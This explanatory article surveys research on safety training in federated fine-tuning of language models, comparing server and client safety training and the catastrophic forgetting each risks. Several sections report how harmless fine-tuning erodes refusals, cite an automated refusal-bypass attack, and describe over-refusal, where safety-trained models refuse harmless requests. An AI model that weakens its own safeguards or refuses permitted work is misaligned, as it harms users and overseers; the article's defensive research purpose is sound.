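# Safety training on the server or on the clients in federated learning, and the problem of catastrophic forgetting

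## What is federated learning, and where in it can safety training take place?

In federated learning, many parties train one machine-learning model together without sharing their data with each other or with the central server that coordinates the training. These parties are called clients, and they may be phones, hospitals or companies. In each round of training, the server sends the model to the clients, they train it on their own data, and the server combines the changed models they send back.

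McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. What people type on a phone includes passwords and private messages, which is one reason not to collect it. It also probably differs a lot from Wikipedia and other text a company could easily get instead. Public or generated examples that stand in for client data are called proxy data, and how well they stand in for it matters a good deal for safety training on the server. McMahan and colleagues point out that clients still have to trust the server to some degree, even though their data stays on the phone. With some simple models, for example, an update reveals exactly which words a user typed.

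Language models were among the first uses of federated learning. McMahan and colleagues wanted to improve next-word prediction on phone keyboards. The much larger models that answer users' requests came later. *Towards Building the Federated GPT* (Zhang, Vahidian and colleagues, 2023) describes the first attempt at federated instruction tuning, the stage of training that turns a model that only continues text into one that does what a user asks. The people who hold good data for this stage often will not share it. Users may want to keep their conversations private, and a drug company's instructions can contain the chemistry of a new product.

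### Instruction data and safety data

Instruction-tuning data consist of pairs of an instruction and a good response. *OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a software framework with a large set of experiments, gives the example of a question about what ICML, the name of an AI conference, stands for, paired with the response "International Conference on Machine Learning." Safety data have the same form, but the instruction asks for something harmful and the response is safe, often a refusal. A mild example would be a request for a text message that tricks a neighbour into revealing her bank password. The response would be a refusal, with a suggestion that a user who has lost access to his own account call the bank.

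Training treats both kinds of pair alike. For an instruction $x$ and a response made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}; \theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each next token of the desired response, and every training step shifts the weights so as to lower it. Nothing in the formula marks a refusal as special. Too many refusals in the data, or badly chosen ones, can therefore lead a model to refuse harmless requests as well, which is over-refusal.

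The same formula shows how a model can lose what it knew. Each step adjusts the weights to fit the current examples, and if those are all of one kind, the loss doesn't measure whether the model gets worse at anything else. In catastrophic forgetting, a model loses earlier learning when it trains further on only different data. Despite the name, the forgetting may be partial.

### One round, step by step

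A large language model has billions of weights, and sending them all back and forth every round would be slow and use a lot of bandwidth. Zhang and colleagues therefore used LoRA, a method introduced in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), and later work has mostly done the same. LoRA freezes the original weights. It pairs a $d$ by $k$ weight matrix $W_0$ with two thin matrices, $B$ ($d$ by $r$) and $A$ ($r$ by $k$), where $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. The model then computes with $W_0 + BA$, and training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together form the adapter. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

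An adapter with $r = 8$ for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as the 16.8 million in the matrix itself. The share for the whole model can be smaller, because not every matrix needs an adapter. In OpenFedLLM, the clients trained and sent 4.194 million weights, about 0.06% as many as the 6,738 million in the frozen base model.

The standard recipe for a round is FedAvg, short for federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. With LoRA it runs as follows:

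1. The server sends the current adapter to the clients taking part in the round. They already have the frozen base model.
2. Each client trains the adapter on its own data for a set number of steps.
3. Each client uploads its changed adapter.
4. The server averages the adapters, weighting each by its client's amount of data. The average is the starting point for the next round.

Often only some of the clients take part in each round. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) ran 100 rounds with ten clients. They selected three clients for each round, and each of the three trained for ten steps on its own 500 examples.

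Over many rounds the procedure works towards one objective:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k L_k(D_k, \theta), \qquad p_k = \frac{N_k}{\sum_i N_i}$$

Here $D_k$ is the dataset of client $k$, $N_k$ is the number of examples in it, $L_k$ is the average loss on those examples, and $p_k$ is the client's share of all the data.

Suppose there are two clients, a hospital with 300 examples and a clinic with 100, so their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. One adapter weight is 0.10 when the round begins. The hospital's training moves it to 0.30 and the clinic's moves it to −0.10. The server then sets it to 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × (−0.10) = 0.20, which is higher than at the start of the round even though the clinic's training lowered it.

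This kind of disagreement is normal because client datasets usually have different distributions. Such datasets are called non-IID, for "not independent and identically distributed". When Zhang and colleagues divided a public set of about 15,000 instructions among ten simulated clients, some clients had no examples of certain kinds of task.

McMahan and colleagues took two networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on a different set of 600 images, and averaged them weight by weight. The average was bad when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. This is why every client in a FedAvg round starts from the same model.

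### Where safety training fits

The objective above has a term for each client and none for the server, so safety data enter it only if they are in some client's $D_k$. Otherwise, the server has to do the safety training before the first round, between rounds, or after the last round. That makes four possible places for safety training.

| When | Who trains | What the clients have taught the model by then |
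|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | The server, or whoever built the base model | Nothing |
| During the rounds | Each client, on its own copy | Some of it, with more in the same training |
| Between rounds | The server, on the averaged model | Part of it, and later rounds can repair losses |
| After the last round | The server, on the final model | All of it, and no client training follows |

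In global safety training, the server performs safety training on the shared model. In local safety training, each client mixes safety data into its own training, which affects the shared model through the average. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) draw this distinction in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*. They choose the local design because, they say, training on the server with only safety data may cause catastrophic forgetting.

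The difference is easy to see in the objective. If client $k$ adds safety examples $S_k$ to its data, the federation minimises

$$\sum_k p_k L_k(D_k \cup S_k, \theta)$$

and every client's ordinary work stays in the sum. A server that trains on a safety set $S$ after the last round starts from the finished weights and minimises $L(S, \theta)$, in which the clients' data no longer appear. By the letter of the definition, safety training on the server before the first round is global too. The worry about forgetting what the clients taught cannot apply there, since they have not taught the model anything yet, though their later training can weaken the safety it started with.

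In practice, the amounts of safety data are small. Al Mamun and colleagues gave each of ten clients 500 examples, of which 15 (3%) were safety data. Ye and colleagues, in their work on safety attacks, had the server train the final adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 examples. Clients can also do safety training as a separate stage. In one part of OpenFedLLM, clients finished instruction tuning and then trained on instructions that each came with a preferred and a dispreferred response. Spadea and Seneviratne (2025), in *Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, compared two ways of doing such preference training on clients. This resembles the local design, except that a client that trains only on preferences in the second stage no longer mixes in its ordinary instruction data.

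The labels "global" and "local" describe who performs the safety training, not whose data it uses. Al Mamun and colleagues drew their safety examples from a public set of 2,483 pairs. A server could send that same file to every client, and the safety training would still be local. A server can also train on more than refusals. In the experiment of Ye, Chai and colleagues, the 1,000 examples mix safety data with ordinary instructions and responses. The server takes these ordinary pairs, called proxy data, from an existing dataset or has a language model generate them. The rules of federated learning do not allow the server to have the clients' own examples.

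So the risk of forgetting depends mainly on the training data, and only secondarily on whether the training happens on the server. A client that trained only on refusals would run the same risk as a server that did. The server matters because the right data is harder to get there, and some methods try to solve this by combining what the server and the clients hold.

### What the usual scores measure

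These experiments repeatedly use two scores. The first, the MD-Judge score, is the percentage of a model's responses, usually to harmful prompts, that a classifier rates as safe. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) created the classifier in *SALAD-Bench* by training a language model with seven billion weights to label a question and its answer, as a pair, safe or unsafe. On HarmBench, a benchmark from outside its training data, the classifier's accuracy was 83.72%, close to GPT-4's 84.46%. Because it makes mistakes, a gap of a few points between two methods deserves some caution.

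The scores also depend on the prompts. Al Mamun and colleagues used 200, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, another public collection of harmful requests. Ye, Chai and colleagues used only AdvBench, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable. Even with the same prompts, the clients' data make a large difference. With honest clients and no safety training on the server, Ye, Chai and colleagues measured a score of 66.15 when the clients held conversations from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot use, and 43.27 when they held conversations from WildChat, another such collection. Because every prompt is harmful, a model that refused all requests, including harmless ones, would score close to 100.

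The MT-1 score partly guards against that last problem. It comes from MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, spread evenly over eight categories such as writing, reasoning, mathematics and coding. A strong language model, typically GPT-4, rates each answer from 1 to 10, and MT-1 is the average rating for answers to the initial questions only. Al Mamun and colleagues describe the scale as 1 to 5, but the benchmark's grading instructions specify 1 to 10, so their scores of about 4.2 are modest.

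GPT-4 is a fair judge of general answers. Zheng and colleagues found that it agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. It was much worse at judging mathematics, where it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials under the default instructions. Scores from different judges are also hard to compare. Spadea and Seneviratne report first-turn scores from about 7 to 9, but they used an open model, JudgeLM-13B, which they say tends to give higher marks than GPT-4.

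MT-1 has a more serious gap for studying forgetting, because its questions are general, while clients join a federation for what is specific to their data. One OpenFedLLM experiment shows this. Four clients held 5,000 examples each, from four different fields. Ye and colleagues trained a separate model on each client's data and another on all four clients' data with FedAvg. They then gave every model several tests, including MT-1 and a test of judging sentiment in financial text, which is scored by F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

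| Training data | MT-1 | Finance (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions only | 4.288 | 0.220 |
| Mathematics only | 4.213 | 0.420 |
| Code only | 4.100 | 0.511 |
| Finance only | 2.213 | 0.834 |
| All four clients, FedAvg | 4.600 | 0.805 |

The finance model has by far the lowest MT-1 score and the best finance score. The models in the first and last rows are about 0.3 points apart on MT-1, yet one is good at the finance task and the other is very poor at it. Safety training on the server could in principle lower the federated model's finance score from 0.805 to 0.220 while barely changing its MT-1 score. An experiment therefore has to test the model on the clients' own tasks, before and after safety training, to find out whether the clients' specialist knowledge survives.

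## Why is safety training before federation not enough?

A federation can start from a model whose developer has already trained it to refuse harmful requests, but those refusals often do not last. When clients fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own smaller datasets, its refusals can weaken even if the data contain nothing harmful. Safety training may then have to be repeated, so it matters whether the server or the clients are better placed to do it. The usual argument for local safety training concerns the reverse problem, in which the model forgets what it learned from the clients while it learns safety.

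Ordinary fine-tuning by a single party can weaken a model's safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and responses. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the answers for harm from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar collection, did slightly less damage. Mixing 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 19.7%, still far above the original 5.5%, and using 1,000 examples did no better.

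### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes for the loss of safety: catastrophic forgetting and a built-in tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss as forgetting, and reports it in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after training on mathematics, sentiment and code. But forgetting alone doesn't explain why models lose the ability to refuse so much faster than other abilities that are also missing from the training data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) sorts the proposed explanations into those based on the data and those based on the model.

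Some harmless examples weaken a model's safety training much more than others. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) computed a gradient for each example in the Dolly dataset, which describes how that example alone would change the model's weights. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on different sets of 3,000 examples. With random examples, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose from 2.1% to 12.7%. It rose to 18.4% with the examples that had the largest gradients, and to 5.8% with those that had mid-sized gradients. The three sets ranked in the same order for Llama-3.1-8B.

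The large gradients came mainly from tasks with short answers, such as classification, where a chat model would normally write at length. A clinic training a model to assign diagnosis codes would have this kind of data. Training on the large-gradient examples also left the model closer to its state before safety training than training on examples with mid-sized gradients did. This fits an idea called elasticity, that a model tends to revert to its original training because that involved far more data than safety training did.

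Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that after harmless fine-tuning, a model still detects harmful requests, but detecting them no longer reliably leads to a refusal. When they fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 6.2% to 75.4% on HEx-PHI, a benchmark from Qi and colleagues. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

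Part of their evidence is sharpness, which measures how strongly the probability of the desired answer reacts to small changes in the most sensitive direction of the weights. In one part of the final layer, sharpness for refusals rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions in a model trained on those instead. They also copied the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing words over complying ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since hardly any computation remains after the final layer. The repairs are more persuasive. Ten safety examples brought the rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did the same after fine-tuning on 5,000. So few examples seem unlikely to have taught the model afresh what is harmful.

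Guo and colleagues also tested whether more safety training beforehand would help. They gave the models extra safety examples, fine-tuned them on Alpaca, and repeated the runs with LoRA, the method that federations normally use. These are the results for Llama, as the percentage of harmful requests fulfilled:

| Safety training beforehand | Before fine-tuning | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
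|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| With 256 more examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| With about 10,000 more | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |

The figures for training all weights probably exaggerate the problem. In the first row, that training also cut the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0, so it damaged much more than refusals. The LoRA runs did less damage, with an MMLU score of 65.3 even after 5,000 examples, and they are the better guide to a federation. LoRA protects the model well at first but much less later. With Qwen, the loss after 5,000 examples was smaller, at 9.1%, but extra safety training beforehand raised it to 21.2% and 16.7%. More safety training before federation is therefore not a reliable fix.

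### The geometric account

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, try to explain why training on an unrelated task should touch refusals at all. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights of the safe model and $\Delta\theta$ a small change to them. The loss of safety is then roughly

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how much the model's safe responses change in probability when the weights move in each direction. Only a few directions matter much. Among billions of weights, a random change would almost entirely miss them.

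Training is not random, though, and its path bends. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the new task at the start, and $\nabla g$ is the matrix that describes how this gradient changes as the weights move, then after a training time $t$ the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\, g + O(t^3)$$

Suppose $g$ has almost no component in the sensitive directions. The first term is then harmless, but the second can still push the weights along those directions by an amount that grows with $t^2$. Safety loss depends on the square of that amount, so it grows with $t^4$. Doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16, which would explain why refusals seem to hold for a while and then collapse.

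Springer and colleagues prove this fourth-power growth as a lower bound for early training, provided the bend points into the sensitive directions. Their experiments confirm that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but do not measure the growth rate. They had another model rate harmfulness from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning on 100 mathematics problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's rating from 1.24 to 3.42 with all weights trained and to 3.63 with LoRA. LLaMA-3.2-3B's rating rose from 1.11 to 1.38 with all weights trained, but was 1.10 with LoRA. They state that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but this LoRA result and another, on summarising dialogues, show no increase.

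They also tried to predict the harm from how much a model's weight changes overlap with the sensitive directions. The prediction mostly worked when all weights were trained but failed for LoRA. The theory is so far only suggestive as an explanation of what happens in a federation, which trains adapters and averages them every round.

### How much is due to poor training settings?

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the loss of safety to the choice of training settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with different learning rates (how far each step moves the weights), batch sizes (how many examples each step averages over), and numbers of batches combined before each step. They counted an answer to a harmful request as unsafe if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. With their default settings, 16.0% of answers were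 unsafe, compared with 4.6% with the best settings they found. The MT-Bench score also rose slightly, from 4.46 to 4.89. Smaller and steadier steps keep the model close to its original weights, where it still refuses harmful requests.

This is a serious objection, and Qi and colleagues had already found that high learning rates and small batches made things worse. But the drop to under 5% was for one model on one dataset. On Alpaca, the best settings left 8.1% of Llama's answers unsafe. On Dolly, they left 13.3% for a Qwen model and 18.3% for a Phi model, down from 63.5% and 49.0%. Kim and colleagues say they followed Qi and colleagues' settings, but their default batch size was 8 per processor, while Qi and colleagues used 128 for the Llama run that ended at 16.1%. Poor settings therefore account for a large part of the worst results, but models still lose some safety with better settings.

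The choice of data mattered as much. After training on 15,000 examples from Orca, a collection built around longer explanations, the model gave no unsafe answers. That would fit Bach and colleagues' finding about short answers, though neither group tested the connection.

Kim and colleagues also propose keeping a moving average of the weights during training:

$$\theta_{\text{EMA},t} = \eta\,\theta_{\text{EMA},t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

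Here $\theta_t$ are the weights after step $t$, and $\eta$ sets how much of the old average to keep. With $\eta = 0.25$, unsafe answers fell to 2.7% on Dolly, without any safety data. The paper's explanation is that the average retains the original model's safety. The formula doesn't fully support this, because with $\eta = 0.25$ the original weights' direct share in the average drops below 0.1% after five steps. The benefit may come from something else, such as a detail of the implementation.

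### Can a server enforce good settings on clients?

A server can set the learning rate and batch size in the software it sends to clients, and honest clients will presumably use them. The server cannot easily check that they do, because, as *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out, it typically sees only their LoRA updates. It could limit how much an adapter changes in each round, but a small change can still be harmful.

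Good settings are also harder to find in a federation. Kim and colleagues say the search takes a lot of compute even for a single party, since it requires many training runs. In a federation, the clients would have to train again for each trial, and settings that suit one client's data may not suit another's. Small datasets are a further limit, since a client with 500 examples and a batch size of 128 takes only about four steps per pass through its data.

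Restricting how much clients change the model can also reduce performance. *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning...* (2026) compares FedAvg with FedProx, a variant that penalises clients for moving away from the model the server sent. When clients trained robot-control models on different tasks, FedAvg succeeded 97.5% of the time and FedProx 94.25%, because the penalty also held back useful learning. This isn't direct evidence about refusals, but imposing caution on clients with unusual data is likely to reduce performance somewhat.

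The clients would have to keep the moving average themselves, even though the server already averages weights. Clients in federated experiments often take ten steps per round, so a server that updated the moving average once a round might lose most of the benefit. When Kim and colleagues updated it every ten steps instead of every step, 12.7% of answers were unsafe, not far below the 16.0% without it.

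The server can, on its own, test the shared model on harmful prompts after every round. These tests would show if refusals were weakening, and the server could then stop training or repair the model.

### What federation adds

Federated training runs are long. Ye and colleagues ran 100 rounds in their work on safety attacks, for a total of 1,000 sequential steps. In *Safe-FCL*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained on four tasks in sequence, with 1,000 steps for each. Al Mamun and colleagues had each client go through its data ten times per round for 30 rounds, or 300 passes in total. By comparison, the LoRA run that took Llama to 44.8% in Guo and colleagues' experiments lasted about 780 steps. The comparison is rough because learning rates and data differ, and averaging changes what a step does. Averaging cancels changes on which clients disagree, but it would probably not cancel a shared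 drift away from refusing if all clients train the model to comply with ordinary requests. These experiments do not isolate that effect.

Clients' models also drift away from the shared model. *FedRot-LoRA* (2026) reports that with non-IID data, the clients' adapters stayed at a distance from the shared one throughout training. This drift is concerning because Kim and colleagues found more unsafe answers in models that had moved further from their original weights. However, the shared model also moves during training, so a client's distance from it doesn't measure how much safety was lost.

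The server also cannot inspect the clients' data. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own can check its data for harmful text, or for the short-answer examples that Bach and colleagues found so damaging. A federation's server has to rely on its clients to do this, and they may not know what their data contains. *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten clients fine-tuning a safety-trained Qwen model when 40% of the data was harmful and the clients didn't know it. An automated method for getting around refusals then succeeded in 77% of cases. Because so much of the data was harmful, this is weak evidence about the effects of harmless fine-tuning.

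Other federated experiments come closer to showing a loss of safety, but they report scores after training, which cannot show a loss without the starting model's score. When all clients were honest, Tao and colleagues measured an MD-Judge score of about 76 with conversations from LMSYS-Chat and about 53 with WildChat. Ye and colleagues had also found a higher score with LMSYS-Chat. Al Mamun and colleagues report a score of 38.5 for federated training without safety data, but they describe their starting model as "pre-trained Llama2-7B", which may never have had safety training.

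A clean test would measure a safety-trained model's refusals, train it in a federation on harmless data only, and measure again. None of these experiments does that. The argument that safety training erodes in federated learning therefore relies on results from fine-tuning by single parties. The inference is reasonable because each client does ordinary fine-tuning within a round, but the size of the effect after averaging is unknown.

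Al Mamun and colleagues go further, arguing that fine-tuning weakens safety whatever the initial alignment, and that clients should therefore do safety training during the rounds. The Orca result and some of the short LoRA runs are exceptions. Even where erosion is severe, it shows only that the model needs safety training during or after the clients' training. The server could also do this, unless its training makes the model forget what it learned from the clients.

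## What does a model forget when the server trains it on safety data alone?

Al Mamun and colleagues give their forgetting argument for local safety training in a single sentence. Written out in full, it runs as follows:

1. The server has safety data and nothing else to train on.
2. Training on safety data alone changes weights that the clients' tasks need.
3. Nothing in the server's loss resists those changes, because the clients' data do not appear in it.
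4. The model therefore loses what the clients taught it.

Al Mamun and colleagues did not test this, since only the clients did safety training in their experiments. They later repeat the worry and add that it is unclear how much data would prevent the forgetting. Their evidence is *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2023), which studied models trained by a single party.

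The first premise is partly a choice, because a server can also train on proxy data, and the third holds only if the first does. The second is a factual claim, and how much a model forgets depends on how true it is.

### An example with two weights

A model can forget even when safety and the clients' tasks are fully compatible. Suppose a model has only two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the two losses are

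$$L_{\text{client}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - 1)^2, \qquad L_{\text{safety}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2)^2$$

The clients' tasks require $w_1 = 1$ and do not depend on $w_2$, while safety requires $w_1 + w_2 = 0$. The point $(1, -1)$ satisfies both conditions, but federated training ends at $(1, 0)$, where the client loss is 0 and the safety loss is 0.5.

The server now trains on safety data only. The gradient of the safety loss is $(w_1 + w_2,\; w_1 + w_2)$, so each step lowers both weights by the same amount. Training stops at (0.5, −0.5), where the safety loss is 0 and the client loss has risen to 0.125. To reach (1, −1), the server would have needed to change only $w_2$, and nothing in the safety loss favors doing so.

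Proxy data would supply the preference. Suppose they add $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - 0.9)^2$ to the server's loss, a term that is smallest at $w_1 = 0.9$, close to the right value. Training then ends at (0.9, −0.9), where the client loss is 0.005, or 1/25 of the loss without proxy data. Less accurate proxy data could give no benefit or do harm. If the added term were smallest at 0.5, the client loss would be 0.125, the same as without proxy data. At 0.2, it would be 0.32, which is worse than without them.

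For models of any size, a small safety step of size $\eta$ changes the client loss by roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{client}} \approx -\eta\, \langle g_{\text{safety}},\, g_{\text{client}} \rangle$$

where the $g$'s are the gradients of the two losses. The client loss rises when the product is negative, which means that the two gradients pull against each other. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, derive the same condition for safety training and reasoning ability. In the example, the product is zero at (1, 0), because the client loss is at its minimum there and has no gradient. After one step with $\eta = 0.1$, the weights are (0.9, −0.1), the gradients are (0.8, 0.8) and (−0.1, 0), and the product is −0.08. A check for conflict at the very start of safety training would therefore have found nothing wrong.

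### The experiment behind the argument

Zhao and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B in three stages. They first fine-tuned it on safe examples. Then, in a stage that corresponds to the clients' training in a federation, they trained it on 5,000 examples. Half were unsafe, and the rest were a mixture of safe examples and ordinary tasks, including questions from SQuAD, a reading test. Finally, they fine-tuned it on safe examples again, as a server with only safety data would.

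They ran the experiment with biased examples, with toxic examples, and with both. The bias score ranges from 0 for a model that has no preference to 1 for one that always picks the stereotype. The toxicity score comes from a classifier, and lower is again better. The F1 score, out of 100, is for the SQuAD questions. Each cell in the table below gives the safety score followed by F1.

| Training | Biased data | Toxic data | Both |
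|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.00 / 45.7 | 0.03 / 45.7 | 0.02 / 45.7 |
| After the second stage | 0.57 / 82.4 | 0.45 / 76.6 | 0.53 / 80.7 |
| After safety fine-tuning | 0.01 / 75.7 | 0.05 / 68.1 | 0.02 / 71.7 |
| Safe examples mixed into the second stage instead | −0.41 / 79.3 | 0.43 / 76.2 | 0.46 / 77.9 |

Safety fine-tuning removed nearly all the bias and toxicity but lowered F1 by 6.7, 8.5 and 9.0 points. This directly supports the second premise. However, the second stage had raised F1 by 31 to 37 points, so the model lost between 18% and 28% of that gain.

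During safety fine-tuning, the model also forgot unsafe examples faster and to a greater extent than useful ones. Zhao and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop in word overlap between the model's responses and those it had learned. The difference appeared for bias, toxicity and a third set of harmful conversations, but only under two conditions.

The gap between how much a model forgot unsafe examples and how much it forgot reading questions depended partly on the model's size. It was wide in LLaMA-7B, narrower in smaller GPT-2 models, and absent in one with 334 million weights. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better at distinguishing unsafe examples, which are the opposite of the safety data, from reading questions, which have little to do with it. The number of weights being trained does not seem to explain the gap, since the gap also appeared when they trained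 only the last block of each model.

The other condition was that the safety data had to match the type of harm. When the model had learned toxic text and the safety data were about bias, the forgetting rate for toxic examples after 1,000 steps was about 19%, compared with about 60% for matching safety data. The rate for unrelated examples was about 21%, so the model was losing useful and toxic material alike. A server without access to the clients' data would therefore need safety data that cover many kinds of harm, or the model might forget useful material without forgetting harmful material any faster.

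The last row of the table comes closest to local safety training. Zhao and colleagues added one safe example for every example in the second stage and trained on everything together. This preserved more of the model's question-answering ability than safety fine-tuning did, but toxicity barely fell. The bias score went from 0.57 to −0.41, so the model was now biased against stereotypes almost as strongly as it had been biased towards them. Because half the original data was unsafe, the safe examples had a lot of unsafe training to counteract, and we can infer little from this result about honest clients with mostly harmless data.

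Two other methods did better. Prompting the model to avoid stereotypes or toxic language lowered the three safety scores to 0.10, 0.29 and 0.18 and left F1 almost unchanged. ForgetFilter, which uses the selective forgetting, runs all three stages once, discards the second-stage examples that the model forgot most, and repeats the second stage on the rest, starting from the original model. Its safety scores were 0.08, 0.11 and 0.08, with F1 at 83.1, 77.8 and 79.4. In a federation, the clients would have to train twice and do the filtering themselves, since it needs their examples.

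### Would correction between rounds last?

A server could also correct the model repeatedly, between rounds. Zhao and colleagues tested something similar by alternating 2,000-step sessions on partly biased data with 2,000-step sessions on unbiased data, reusing the same biased examples each time. Safety fine-tuning removed the bias, but the bias returned as soon as training on the biased data resumed, and over the sessions it grew stronger than it had been at first. Models of other sizes behaved the same way. The prompt also became less effective over time, while filtering kept bias much lower throughout.

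If clients' data contain unsafe material, the next round of client training may undo the server's correction. The federation would therefore have to release its model right after a correction, before clients train it again. Removing the unsafe examples from the clients' data would have a more lasting effect.

The test was much harsher than training in most federations would be. Half the examples were unsafe, and each session lasted 2,000 steps, while a client often takes only ten in a round. Training on harmless data also weakens refusals, but ten steps probably have little effect on a LoRA adapter.

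If bias returns this quickly, safety fine-tuning had suppressed it without erasing it. The same could be true of useful skills, in which case the next round of client training might quickly restore any that the correction weakened. Zhao and colleagues tracked only bias in this test, so they do not show whether question answering recovers. If it does, forgetting matters most in the final correction, because the clients do no training after it.

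### The safety tax

More recent experiments measure how much general ability a single model loses through safety training. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax or, following *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the safety tax. Huang and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Training one of these models, s1.1-32B, to reason had raised its average score on three tests of mathematics and science from 40.8 to 63.4. Huang and colleagues then trained all its weights in five passes through 1,000 safety examples.

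Training on short, uniform refusals lowered the average to 32.5, below its level before the model learned to reason. Training on refusals that included a long chain of thought lowered it only to 56.3. But the short refusals cut the share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully from 60.4% to 0.8%, while the reasoned refusals cut it only to 30.8%. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seemed unavoidable.

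Later work suggests that much of this forgetting is avoidable. Huang and colleagues had found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only one point on a science test when the safety data also came from a DeepSeek-R1 model, and they guessed that familiar-sounding data do less damage. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested that guess by having a model rewrite the safety data in its own words before training on them. The average reasoning score of s1.1-7B fell from 57.8 to 18.5 with the original short refusals, but only to 48.7 with the rewritten ones. After training on the rewritten data, the model still responded safely to 96.3% of harmful prompts. For a model with 32 billion weights, the score fell from 68.4 to 47.0 with the original data and to 60.1 with the rewritten data.

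Reasoning accuracy also depended on the amount of safety data, falling from 56.6% to 16.4% as Xie and colleagues went from 100 to 600 of the original examples. They report 29.0% for what appears to be the same 600-example condition in another experiment, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Yet ten examples were enough to raise the share of safe responses from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. Similarly, if the server in the two-weight example stops halfway, at (0.75, −0.25), it has removed three quarters of the safety loss but caused only a quarter of the eventual increase in client loss.

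Using very little safety data only partly solves the problem, though. After training on ten examples, the model answered 30% to 52% of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, down from 100% before safety training.

### Lost knowledge or too many refusals?

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing the second premise directly in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They trained three chat models only on 4,000 harmful requests with safe responses, once updating all weights and once using LoRA. They then tested general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (MATH-500) and coding (HumanEval).

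| Model | Test | Before | All weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge | 54.5 | 9.3 | 53.5 |
| | Mathematics | 45.8 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| | Coding | 68.6 | 66.3 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Knowledge | 70.4 | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| | Mathematics | 71.2 | 60.4 | 70.2 |
| | Coding | 80.9 | 79.7 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Knowledge | 56.8 | 6.3 | 53.4 |
| | Mathematics | 10.0 | 0.4 | 12.6 |
| | Coding | 40.2 | 39.0 | 40.2 |

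Training all weights sharply lowered the knowledge scores of Llama and Mistral. The knowledge test, MMLU, is multiple choice with four options, so random guessing would score about 25, and a model that scores 9.3 has probably stopped giving usable answers. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that these models often refused harmless instructions. Llama's coding score also hardly changed, which would be strange if the training had wiped out its knowledge in general.

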